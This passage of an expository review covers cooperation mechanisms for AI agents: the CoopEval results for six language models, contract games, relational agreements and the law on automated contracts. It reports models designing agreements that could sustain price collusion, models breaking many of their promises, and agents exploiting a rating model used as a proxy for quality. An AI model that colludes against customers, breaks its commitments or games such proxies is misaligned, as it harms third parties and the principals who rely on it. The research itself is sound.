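To prevent this, Ivanov and colleagues added two requirements to the mediator's training. On average, an agent that delegates must do at least as well as it would outside, and an agent that stays out must do no better than it would inside. In the three-agent game, the mediator can satisfy both by contributing for two delegators only 75 per cent of the time. The outsider then expects 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, exactly what it would get by joining. The trained mediator arrived at 77 per cent. With payoffs scaled so that 1 is full cooperation, the results were:

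| Agents | No mediator | Mediator that maximises the delegators' total | Mediator with the added requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

If one agent refuses, a mediator that can randomise can cooperate less often instead of ending all cooperation. This makes cooperation in large groups less fragile than it is under an all-or-nothing plan.

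Maximising the total can also leave one agent with too little to make delegating worthwhile. In another game, two cooperators earn 2 each, but the total rises to 5 if the second agent sacrifices its whole payoff to the first. The simple mediator learned to choose the sacrifice, so the second agent refused to delegate, and both agents defected and earned 1 each. The mediator with the added requirements learned to choose cooperation about 60 per cent of the time and the sacrifice about 40 per cent. The second agent then earned about 1.2, slightly more than it would by defecting, and the agents almost always delegated.

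Agents could achieve some gains only by committing for longer. Ivanov and colleagues built a two-step game in which, under mutual cooperation, agent A loses 1 and agent B gains 4 at the first step, and both gain 2 at the second. Defecting throughout earns nothing. When the agents could decide afresh at each step, A delegated to the mediator about 1 per cent of the time at the first step. When they had to delegate for both steps or neither, A delegated 99 per cent of the time.

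That commitment is worth −1 + 2δ to A, so A accepts only if δ is above 1/2. A myopic agent would reject the longer commitment, just as it rejects the single step.

### Six language models and four dilemmas

A learning agent needs new training for each set of rules, but a language model can read them. Tewolde and colleagues could therefore test the same agents under repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts in their CoopEval benchmark. They used six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They instructed each model to maximise its own points.

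Two of the four games were the prisoner's dilemma of the data example and the public goods game in which three agents get back half of every unit contributed. The others work as follows:

- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each pick a number from 2 to 5. If they pick the same number, both earn it. Otherwise both payoffs start from the lower number, and the player who picked it gets 2 more while the other gets 2 less. From 5 each, dropping to 4 earns 6, and the same temptation recurs all the way down to 2.
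- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who at the same time decides whether to share the returns. If both cooperate, they earn 10 each. If the second player keeps the returns, it earns 20 and the investor earns nothing.

In the repetition condition, the prompt gave an 80 per cent chance of another round with the same partner and included the last three rounds. In the reputation condition, the models met a new partner each time and could see that partner's record. In one version, they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.

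For mediators and contracts, each model first designed a proposal. A mediator's plan named one action for each possible number of delegators, and a contract attached a payment to each action. The models then approved or rejected every proposal, and one of the proposals with the most approvals became available. Finally, the models decided whether to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract, and then played the game.

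The researchers ran every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in all. They averaged the results on a scale where 0 means that everybody defects and 1 that everybody cooperates. Their payoffs for each game, converted to the same scale, are:

| Game | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation | Reputation, longer record | Mediators | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
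| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| **Average** | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Almost all the models defected almost all the time when nothing made cooperation worthwhile. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in most games.

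Contracts did best on average, but much of their lead came from the public goods game, and they did worse than repetition in the trust game. The averages have margins of about 0.14 for repetition, 0.08 for mediators and 0.04 for contracts, so it is uncertain whether repetition or mediators did better. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that three runs may be too few to establish how any one combination performs, and draw their conclusions from the totals.

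Reputation did worst of all the mechanisms, although in theory it can support cooperation just as well. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. Seeing more of the partner's past reduced cooperation slightly further. This suggests that marketplaces may not be able to rely on ratings to keep AI agents honest, at least with models like these.

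Contracts worked partly because a group needs only one good proposal. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. If two players' proposals were independent, at least one would meet this standard 96 per cent of the time. The models also had to recognise a good proposal, and in most settings at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Good mediators won votes too, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator.

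The averages also don't show the large transfers between models. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude earned 0.85 on average, less than the 1 it would have earned if nobody had cooperated. Qwen earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 each agent would have earned if all had cooperated. Both figures varied a lot between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". A principal whose agent signs contracts can therefore end up worse off even when contracts help the group.

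Contracts were also the least helpful mechanism in a fifth game, the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and the players only have to coordinate on it. The models averaged 3.67 out of 5 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and between 4.71 and 4.96 with the other mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts may be too complicated for the weaker models.

### Why contracts need less confidence than repetition

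Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users moved to the models that earned them most. All six models began with equal shares of the population. Over 1,000 steps, those with higher payoffs gained share and the others lost it. The average scores changed as follows:

| | Mixed population | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
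| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The researchers left out reputation because its changing partners don't fit the calculation.

Repetition gained the most from selection because a patient agent also has to expect its partner to reciprocate. Suppose a model in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates until its partner defects, with a δ of 0.8. Against a partner that does the same, it earns a discounted total of 10, compared with 7 if it defects from the start. Against a partner that always defects, it earns 1 less than it would by defecting from the start. Cooperation is worth trying if the chance of meeting a reciprocator is at least one in four. At a δ of 0.6, the gain from meeting a reciprocator shrinks from 3 to 0.5, and the chance has to be at least two in three.

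A contract with a large enough fine makes cooperation the better choice whether or not the partner reciprocates, so neither patience nor confidence in the partner matters once the contract is in force. This is a large advantage in a mixed population. After selection, when most of the remaining models reciprocate, repeated play works nearly as well without an enforcer.

The simulation reused the payoffs from the original matches, so a model that did well by luck in three runs would gain share. It also assumes that users notice which models earn more and switch to them. If weak or erratic agents stay in the market, the scores for the mixed population are the better guide.

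### Do language models respond to a stated horizon?

If language models reason about repeated games as the theory assumes, a smaller chance of another round should make them cooperate less. Tewolde and colleagues varied this chance in the prisoner's dilemma. The average payoffs, where 1 is mutual defection and 2 is mutual cooperation, were:

| Chance of another round | Repetition | Reputation | Reputation, longer record |
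|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| 0.8 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 1.36 |
| 0.9 | 1.84 | 1.32 | 1.41 |

With repetition, the payoffs show no trend as the probability of further rounds changes. Tewolde and colleagues note that another group had found the same insensitivity in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Under the simpler form of reputation, the models cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

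The repetition results support only limited conclusions, because the threshold for cooperation in this game is 1/2 and all three values tested are above it. Two agents that trust each other have no reason to behave differently at 0.7 and 0.9. The horizon should still matter to an agent that is unsure of its partner. For cooperation to be worthwhile, the chance of meeting a reciprocator has to be at least 43 per cent at 0.7 but only 11 per cent at 0.9. Either the models were confident enough that their partners would reciprocate, or they weren't making this calculation. Testing values such as 0.1 or 0.3, at which cooperation should collapse, would be much more informative.

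Comparing the games gives a second reason to doubt that the models weigh the future as the theory assumes. With grim trigger, cooperation needs a δ of only 1/4 in the traveller's dilemma, 1/2 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and 5/8 in the trust game. If patience were the main constraint, repetition should have helped most in the traveller's dilemma and least in the trust game, but it recovered 36 per cent of the possible gain in the traveller's dilemma and 89 per cent in the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, when they had no earlier defection to punish.

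The models did behave differently when there were future rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, they averaged 1.10 when they played once and at least 1.77 when they played repeatedly. They took into account that future rounds can make cooperation worthwhile, and many of their written explanations cited self-interest. But a developer can't count on a model to act myopically because it has been told that an interaction will probably end soon.

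These experiments varied the chance of another round but did not ask the models to care less about later points, and every model's goal was still to maximise its total. Pricing agents that Keppo and colleagues told to consider only immediate profit behaved differently from those with a long horizon, so telling a model what to value may work where telling it the chance of another round doesn't. The models in CoopEval also never experienced an early end, because CoopEval ran a fixed number of rounds (15 in the main experiments) whatever chance the prompt gave, and gave later rounds less weight in the score.

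### A longer task with promises that can fail

In CoopEval, an agent makes one decision per round and the consequences are immediate. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which agents act over many turns and one may have to help long before it gets anything back. Two players cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour to enter each one. One starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player scores 20 points for reaching the far corner, plus 5 for each chip it has left, and nothing if it doesn't get there.

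On some boards, the red player can reach the goal alone but the blue player needs at least one red chip. Suppose Blue needs exactly one. Without help, Red scores 70 and Blue scores 0. If Red uses a chip to cover one of Blue's squares, Red drops to 65 and Blue scores 75. Red has no reason to do this unless Blue compensates it. If Blue commits to give Red 10 points when Blue reaches the goal, Red ends with 75 and Blue with 65, and both are better off than without a deal.

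In one version of the game, players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing holds them to it. A player may refuse when the time comes, or may have run out of chips. Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate contracts before the first move, in three forms:

- A trading contract lists the squares that each player will pay for. A program carries out the transfers automatically, and a player that can't pay scores 0 for the whole game.
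- A contract in plain language covers the same kind of trade, but the players' conversation is the only record of it. A separate language model reads the conversation at each turn and decides whether the agreement covers the move.
- A points contract transfers part of a player's final score if that player reaches the goal, as in the example of Red and Blue.

Wyse and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Llama, on 80 boards. They found that contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved, and that models did poorly on boards where only one player needed help. The result extends the case for contracts to tasks with more planning and open-ended negotiation. But each model played only against a copy of itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether contracts help when the players differ, which is when contracts had the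 greatest advantage in CoopEval. Players also score only at the end, so an agent with δ of 0 would have no reason to make the first move.

The plain-language contract is closest to how people enforce agreements, because the enforcer has to interpret what the parties meant. Wyse and colleagues report that their judge model was highly accurate, but it only had to interpret simple terms about who pays for which square on a board that everybody can see.

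The other experiments make enforcement even easier. In CoopEval and in the games of Christoffersen and colleagues, the enforcer is part of the program that runs the game. It sees every action, never accuses anyone wrongly and charges nothing. The models in CoopEval never had to choose fines for an enforcer that might miss an action, so their proposals may be a poor guide to the contracts they would write for one.

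### Cooperation without victims

In all these games, only the players' own payoffs count. The problem with ignoring everyone else is easiest to see in CoopEval's traveller's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues describe its players as two sellers setting prices, each tempted to undercut the other. A score of 1 on their scale therefore means that both sellers charge the highest price, but the game leaves out the customers who would pay it.

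Without any mechanism, the sellers earned 2.19 on average, close to the 2 they would earn at the lowest price. Mediators raised this to 4.00 and contracts to 4.13, out of a possible 5. The models saw only abstract numbers, so they couldn't have known that cooperation might harm anyone, and we can't tell whether they would have refused if they had. But the experiment shows that models can design and adopt agreements that would keep prices high if an enforcer were willing to carry them out.

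Tewolde and colleagues warn in their impact statement that mutually beneficial outcomes can harm society, as in collusion, and they recommend caution in using the research.

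## Agreements that cannot be written down or verified

The enforcers in these experiments saw every move, and the players could describe in advance nearly everything that mattered to them. Outside a game, people can rarely observe or specify so much. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from economists' ideal of a complete contract, which settles what each party owes in every possible situation. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 is incomplete, because it leaves out things both parties take for granted, such as that the seller needn't deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop and the buyer needn't pay if the peas are rotten.

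Contracts are incomplete partly because people can't think of everything and because drafting a clause for each remote event isn't worth the effort. An enforcer may also be unable to verify something that both parties know. Sometimes a party keeps quiet about a gap because raising it would reveal private information. Sometimes the parties leave a question open on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a judge decide once they know more.

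AI agents will run into the same gaps. A platform can confirm that a data file arrived with the right number of records, but if the records are out of date, the receiver may notice within days and still find it hard to prove to anyone else. When two agents research a report together, each can tell from the other's notes whether it read forty sources or four, but the platform has only the finished report. If one agent's supplier fails on a holiday, another agent might be able to step in cheaply, but no clause requires it because nobody foresaw the problem.

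Contract terms also go out of date. *Delegation Rights* (2026) examines AI agents that operate their users' accounts on online platforms. A contract can't easily settle in advance what such an agent may do, because platforms redesign their interfaces, agents become more capable, and new security holes and regulations appear.

### What keeps an unenforced agreement alive

A relational agreement is one that no outsider enforces and that the parties keep because they value their future dealings. The condition for grim trigger also applies here. In terms of a party's fallback, meaning what it would earn if the agreement ended, the agreement holds if

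δ/(1 − δ) × (daily gain over the fallback) ≥ one-time gain from breach.

The factor δ/(1 − δ) is today's value of receiving 1 every day from tomorrow on.

Suppose each of the two data agents can send the other either carefully prepared files or stale ones, which take no effort to prepare and are worth nothing to the receiver. The daily gain from cooperation and the gain from breach are both 1, as before, so δ must be at least 1/2 for cooperation to last if the receiver notices stale files at once. If the receiver takes ten days to notice, the cheating agent gains for ten days, and δ must be at least 0.93.

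Help in emergencies needs more patience because emergencies are rare. Suppose a favour costs the helper 1 and is worth 5 to the other agent, and each agent needs one on 5 per cent of days. Helping each other brings each agent 0.2 a day on average, while refusing a request saves 1 today, so the daily discount factor δ must be at least 0.83. If each needs help on only 1 per cent of days, the threshold is 0.96. With the same payoffs, firms that discount the future at 10 per cent a year could rely on each other for help needed once a decade. They need to foresee only that an emergency will come up eventually, not what it will be.

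When δ is 0, δ/(1 − δ) is also 0, so the condition fails for any positive temptation. Two such agents would send each other stale files to save a hundredth of a unit, even if good files were worth a million units a day to each of them.

### How enforcing part of a deal affects the rest

Most agreements mix terms that a court can enforce with terms that it can't. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, showed that the enforceable terms can support the informal ones or destroy them.

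In their model, a firm employs a worker period after period. Effort makes the worker more likely to produce something valuable, but a court can verify only a stand-in for that value, such as the number of items produced. On some days effort raises the count much more than the value, and on others much less. The worker knows which kind of day it is, so a bonus for the count leads to too much work on the first kind of day and too little on the second.

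The firm can offer a formal bonus based on the count, which a court enforces, and an informal bonus based on the value, which the firm could refuse to pay. If it ever refuses, workers stop believing its promises but still accept formal contracts.

Suppose a valuable result is worth 100 to the firm, and the count is either fairly accurate (its responsiveness to effort has a variance of 0.5) or poor (a variance of 4). With the effort cost and outside wage from Baker and colleagues' 1993 working paper of the same title, their formulas give the following profits per period.

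| Available contracts | Fairly accurate count, δ of 0.93 | Poor count, δ of 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal only | 5.6 | 0 |
| Formal only | 3.6 | 0 |
| Both | 3.6 | 5.0 |

With the fairly accurate count, the firm does worse when a court is available. Without a court, it can promise an informal bonus of 69. Workers can trust this promise because breaking it would cost the firm 5.6 in every later period, which is worth about 69 today. With a court, a firm that broke its promise could switch to the formal contract and still earn 3.6 a period. If it offered the bonus of 69 together with the best formal bonus, keeping the promise would earn it only 2.5 a period more than that fallback, or about 31 today. This is less than the bonus, so the firm would refuse to pay, and workers know this. Smaller promises fail for the same reason. Declining to sign formal contracts now wouldn't help, because the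 firm could still sign one after breaking its promise.

With the poor count, a formal contract alone would lose money, and no informal bonus alone is both large enough to motivate the worker and small enough that the firm would pay it. Adding a formal bonus of 9 makes the relationship slightly more valuable, which is enough to make an informal bonus of 56 credible. The firm has no good fallback if it breaks its promise, because the formal contract is worthless by itself.

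If the firm were myopic, its informal promises would be worthless, and only the "formal only" row would apply. The worker's patience doesn't matter, because only the firm has a promise to keep. Baker and colleagues point out that the firm could instead employ a series of workers for one period each, as long as each learns how the firm treated the earlier ones.

A short-horizon AI agent could work under a relational agreement with a patient principal, as long as the pay arrives within the agent's horizon. The principal would have to make the payment decisions itself, because a myopic purchasing agent would refuse to pay any bonus that nobody could enforce.

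In the working paper, Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer of welding equipment, is an example of formal and informal pay supporting each other. Workers earned about half their pay from piece rates and half from a year-end bonus that depended on their supervisors' judgement. The bonuses came to about half of profits before tax and bonuses, so the company could have gained a lot by withholding them. But its workers were more than twice as productive as the industry average, which made their trust worth keeping. The case fits the model, though it can't show that the bonus would have failed without the piece rates.

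### Partial checks on agents and on sellers

Suppose a platform learns to verify part of the work that goes into the data files and enforces that part with fines. The agents can still keep up the rest informally. The threshold for doing so is the cost of the unverified part divided by its worth to the receiver:

| Part that the platform verifies | Payoff from that part alone | δ needed for the rest |
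|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.50 |
| Costs 0.5, worth 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.36 |
| Costs 0.5, worth 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.83 |

Full cooperation is worth 2 to each agent in every row. Agents with a δ of 0.6 cooperate fully without any checks, but if the platform verifies the more valuable part, they stop doing the rest and earn 1.9. Verifying the less valuable part raises the payoff of agents with a δ of 0.4 from 1 to 2. Myopic agents have no informal cooperation for a partial check to undermine, and they earn only the payoff from the verified part, so the platform should verify the more valuable part.

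The two sellers who share a monopoly profit also have a relational agreement, even if they never discussed it, and they too need a δ of at least 1/2. Suppose a large buyer offers a standing contract worth 20 a day to any seller that abandons the high price. The price war then costs a seller 30 a day instead of 50, and the threshold rises to 0.63. A contract worth 40 would raise it to 0.83. A better fallback helps customers in this case because it makes the high price harder to sustain.

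Lawful contracts between the sellers can have the opposite effect. If they also run a joint delivery service that earns each of them 10 a day and would end once the price war began, undercutting costs each seller 60 a day from then on, and the threshold falls to 0.45. An enforcer that refuses to enforce the price agreement may still strengthen it by enforcing the delivery contract. This can't happen between myopic sellers, because they ignore all later losses, including that of the delivery business.

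### Do formal contracts replace goodwill?

Laboratory experiments with people have had mixed results. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2024) reports eight experiments in which a principal offered a wage and an agent then chose an effort level from 1 to 20. Each unit of effort was worth 35 to the principal, and each unit after the first cost the agent 7. In some conditions, the principal could add a fine for missing a stated effort level or a bonus for reaching it. Neither could exceed 80, which is enough to make a selfish agent choose an effort of 12 but no more. At that level, the principal and agent would gain 343 together, compared with 567 at full effort.

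Anything above 12 therefore depended on goodwill. When the incentives were strong enough to work, agents gave no more than the incentives induced, although they were willing to give more without incentives. The damage continued after the experimenters removed the incentives, and was largest in repeated relationships. It came mostly from principals offering lower wages, while the agents' tendency to repay a good wage with effort hardly changed.

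Lazzarini, Miller and Zenger (2004), in *Order with Some Law*, varied how often the same people traded with each other and how much a contract cost. Contracts that enforced the verifiable parts of an exchange helped people keep to the unverifiable parts, especially when they were unlikely to trade again. There was no sign that contracts displaced reciprocity. One possible reason this differs from the result of Gächter and colleagues is that these contracts left a separate part of the exchange to goodwill, while the fines and bonuses of Gächter and colleagues targeted the same effort that goodwill would have supplied.

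*Naughty or nice?*, another laboratory study, tested whether formal incentives support or undermine informal ones in repeated trade between a buyer and a seller. The two supported each other in some situations, but formal incentives did not undermine informal ones as the theory predicted. The suggested explanation is that people don't punish broken promises as the model assumes. In the model of Baker and colleagues, a worker whom the firm has cheated still accepts its formal contracts. If real workers leave instead, court-enforced contracts don't give the firm a better fallback after it breaks a promise.

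*Law, Informal Institutions and Trust* (2015), a review of studies of whole economies, dealings between firms and laboratory experiments, concludes that formal enforcement normally replaces trust, except when people see the enforcement as legitimate or when they share no strong norms of fairness. The second exception might apply to a marketplace of agents from many developers.

A protective rule can also weaken informal cooperation by removing a punishment. *Institutions and Contract Enforcement*, by Falk, Huffman and MacLeod, found that barriers to dismissal sharply reduced workers' performance because firms could no longer threaten to fire them. Effort was high during probation and dropped once the protection began. Patient agents might similarly put in less effort on a platform that made it hard to drop a trading partner.

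Some informal cooperation doesn't depend on the future. In *Norms and Contracting*, Kessler and Leider (2011) let people make simple contracts before playing one of four games. In every game, the most effective contract included an unenforceable "handshake" agreement to take the best joint action, and in three of them the handshake alone did at least as well as any other contract. Kessler and Leider argue that an agreement sets a norm, which people dislike breaking. A myopic agent trained to have the same dislike would keep its agreements even at a δ of 0. But it would also keep an agreement with another seller about prices, unless it was trained to make an exception.

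Language models can also let a contract displace goodwill, as new details from the board game of Wyse and colleagues suggest. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, the contracts covered only about 1.3 squares per player, so the players usually had to exchange further promises during play. These are the results on those boards:

| | No contract | Contract in code | Contract in plain language |
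|---|---|---|---|
| Both players reached the goal | 61% | 79% | 46% |
| Further promises proposed per game | – | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Further promises accepted per game | – | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The plain-language contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but the players seem to have relied on them too much. Models cited the existing contract in 94 per cent of their refusals to trade further under plain-language contracts, and in 74 per cent under coded ones. Trading without contracts was often unreliable too, since players failed to keep 32 per cent of their promises on average across all boards, from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for the smaller Qwen model. Wyse and colleagues ran most models only once on each board, so the gaps between contract types are less certain than the percentages suggest.

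### What better checking can reach

Software can verify some things that a court can't. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes contracts between firms that list the kinds of task one firm's agent may request from another's. The system automatically rejects any other request and keeps an attributable record of the refusal. This record can establish who requested what, but not whether the work was done well.

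*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to prevent breaches. An agent works inside a program that controls its access to the outside world. Before each action, the agent must give the program a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract, and the program checks the proof. Both parties can confirm beforehand which program is running.

In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The program blocks any booking that would take spending above €2,000 and sends the passport only to the consulate. It also holds the agency's €300 fee until the agency's agent proves that the bookings and the visa are in place. Because the agent can't take a forbidden action, its discount factor δ doesn't matter.

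The family also wants good hotels, which no formula can define. So when the parties sign, they agree on a language model and a prompt, and accept the model's rating as the measure of quality. The agency's agent can't book a partner hotel that pays the agency commission, because the model rates it 5 out of 10 and the contract requires 7. Asking the model again doesn't help, because the program keeps the first rating. But the agency could still look for hotels that the model overrates, perhaps because of flattering photos. The rating is a stand-in for quality, as the count was in Baker and colleagues' model, and an agent can exploit the difference between the rating and actual quality. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcement can't repair an agreement whose terms are wrong.

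*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends checking results directly only when they are easy to verify and leave little room for opinion. For other tasks, it suggests an auditing agent, a certified human expert or a panel. It also describes a scheme in which several agents judge the work and those who agree with the majority share a reward. This rewards judges for guessing what the others will say, so it works only if the truth is the easiest thing for them to agree on. When one agent passes work to another, which then passes on part of it, someone has to check the work at every step.

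Reading the other agent's code helps if the code is a short program whose behaviour the reader can work out. It helps much less with a language model, because nobody can reliably tell from its parameters how carefully it will check its sources. A patient principal can partly make up for this by approving careful work as its agent does it, but only if the principal can recognise careful work.

More checking can make unverified work worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research by Holmström and Milgrom, who argued that schools may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward test scores, because the reward draws effort away from teaching that tests don't measure. In the same way, an agent that earns a bonus for each verified record will spend less time making sure the records are useful.

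Economists often suggest using ownership to deal with gaps in a contract. The party whose unverifiable decisions matter most should own the asset, because it will then bear the consequences of its choices. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to rewarding an AI system for the success of the whole activity it contributes to. However, an owner takes care of an asset largely for its later returns, and an agent with δ = 0 would count only today's returns.

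They also use an example of a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on vases. A human mover whose contract didn't mention vases would still walk around it. The mover might otherwise have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel guilty. An agent with δ of 0 would ignore the lost job and the bad reputation. The remaining deterrents would be an immediate charge for the damage and any dislike of causing damage that the agent acquired in training. The charge would require someone to decide promptly that avoiding the vase was part of the job.

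Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that any robust solution will need outside norms and institutions to fill these gaps as they appear. They doubt that designers could write the norms into the agent beforehand, since the right action depends on the circumstances. For example, the mover should knock over the vase if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need.

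## Courts: which agreements the law enforces and which it voids

The proposal to build short-horizon agents needs an enforcer that upholds useful agreements and refuses to enforce harmful ones. Courts already do this. If a seller takes payment for a dataset and never delivers it, a court will award the buyer damages. If two sellers sign a contract to keep prices high and one undercuts the other, a court in the United States or the European Union will award the other seller nothing, and both may face penalties for signing.

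In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this covers almost any contract, since a buyer who commits to one supplier stops buying from others. Courts therefore treat price fixing, bid rigging and similar deals between competitors as illegal in themselves (*per se*), and judge most other agreements under a "rule of reason", according to whether they harm competition. *Regulating Collusion*, a review by Chassang and Ortner (2022), describes an early bid-rigging case. In 1899 the Supreme Court ruled against pipe makers who had rigged bids, although they claimed their prices were reasonable.

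Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out a similar scheme in three steps. The first paragraph prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition, such as fixing prices or sharing out markets. The second makes prohibited agreements automatically void. The third lifts the prohibition from an agreement that meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
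- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- Its restrictions are indispensable to the benefit.
- It doesn't let the parties eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

In the example of the two sellers, undercutting gains a seller 50 for a day, so a fine above 50 would keep both at the monopoly price. If the contract is void, the fine doesn't deter undercutting. But sellers who think a court might enforce the contract anyway can write in a larger fine. If they put the chance at one in ten, a fine above 500 deters undercutting as well as a certain fine above 50 does. Courts therefore have to be reliable in refusing to enforce such contracts, unless the sellers have too little money to pay large fines.

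Court judgments come too late to influence myopic agents, so the law affects them mainly through platforms and payment firms, which can expect legal trouble if they collect fines for a cartel.

### Contracts that software makes

Courts must also be willing to uphold the useful contracts that agents make, including those no person has read. In the United States, the main legal source is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the states. Its section on automated transactions, which Minnesota enacted as *Automated Transactions*, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Act.

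Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains that the Act also lets customers reverse a mistaken transaction if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error, and that no contract term can take this right away. A provider can protect itself by asking the customer to confirm each purchase, but frequent confirmations make the agent less useful.

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which national legislatures can enact or adapt. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide. Its main rules are:

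- A contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed the software's actions.
- The software's actions count as those of the person who uses it for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another way to decide this. An unexpected result doesn't change whose action it was.
- The other party can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. Countries may leave this rule out.
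- A party that breaks a rule of law can't escape the consequences merely because it used automated software, unless national law provides otherwise.

Suppose a seller's agent normally charges 2 for a data file but mistakenly offers it for 0.002. Under the third rule, a buyer who should have recognised the mistake can't insist on delivery. If the mistaken price were 1.80, the buyer could think it was an ordinary discount, so the seller would bear the loss.

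The Model Law leaves the ban on cartels intact. Under it, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it, but the guide makes clear that a contract can still be invalid on other grounds. A price-fixing agreement between two pricing agents is as void as one signed by their principals, and the principals can't use the software as an excuse.

### What the agent agreed to

In an ordinary online purchase, the buyer sees the seller, the terms and the price, and then clicks. The law firm FBT Gibbons points out in *Contracting by Agent* that an agent separates these steps in time. A user might set a budget and some preferences on Monday, and the agent might accept a merchant's terms on Thursday. If the acceptance legally took place on Monday, the user may never have agreed to the merchant's terms, including a clause that sends disputes to arbitration.

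It may also be unclear what the agent was allowed to do. Suppose a user tells an agent to spend at most 100, and it spends 150. If the law treats the agent as a tool, the user is responsible for the purchase, just as they would be for a mistake made with a calculator. If the law treats the agent like a human representative, the purchase binds the user only if the agent had authority to make it or the user had led the merchant to believe it did. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic Commerce* describes two cases in which the defendants argued that their software was more than a tool. In one, Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer because the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The Canadian tribunal disagreed and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

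The other case involved Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. After a fault in Quoine's system, a trader's software sold ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that the software's knowledge should count as the trader's. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled against Quoine in 2020, looking at what the programmer had known and expected when writing the software. That approach works for a program with fixed rules, but a language model's developer can't foresee most of the deals the model will make, and the user may know nothing about any particular one. The Model Law's drafters considered a rule for deciding what a party knew or intended when its software acted, but left the matter to judges.

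Even if the rules were clear, the parties would need evidence. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, by the American Arbitration Association, introduces a paper by its president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman on disputes in which nobody can explain what an agent agreed to, or on whose authority. In its dispute with the AI company Perplexity, Amazon argued that it couldn't tell Perplexity's shopping agent from a human user because the agent didn't identify itself, according to Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction*. A merchant in that position can't know to keep the evidence needed for a dispute over an agent.

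*Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), a podcast episode from Consumer Finance Monitor, raises the prospect of class actions over a single error repeated in thousands or millions of transactions. A $3 overcharge isn't worth a lawsuit to one customer, but across a million customers it totals $3 million. Some automated payments, such as those in stablecoins, may be irreversible, in which case a court can order compensation but can't simply cancel the payment.

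Firms can settle some of these questions in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted model terms for automated contracts between businesses for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved them. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, providers of shopping agents already rely on contract terms, error-prevention features and logs of what the agent did. A log can show what the agent accepted, but if the user's instruction was vague, a court may still have to decide whether the user authorised it.

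### Contract rights for AI systems

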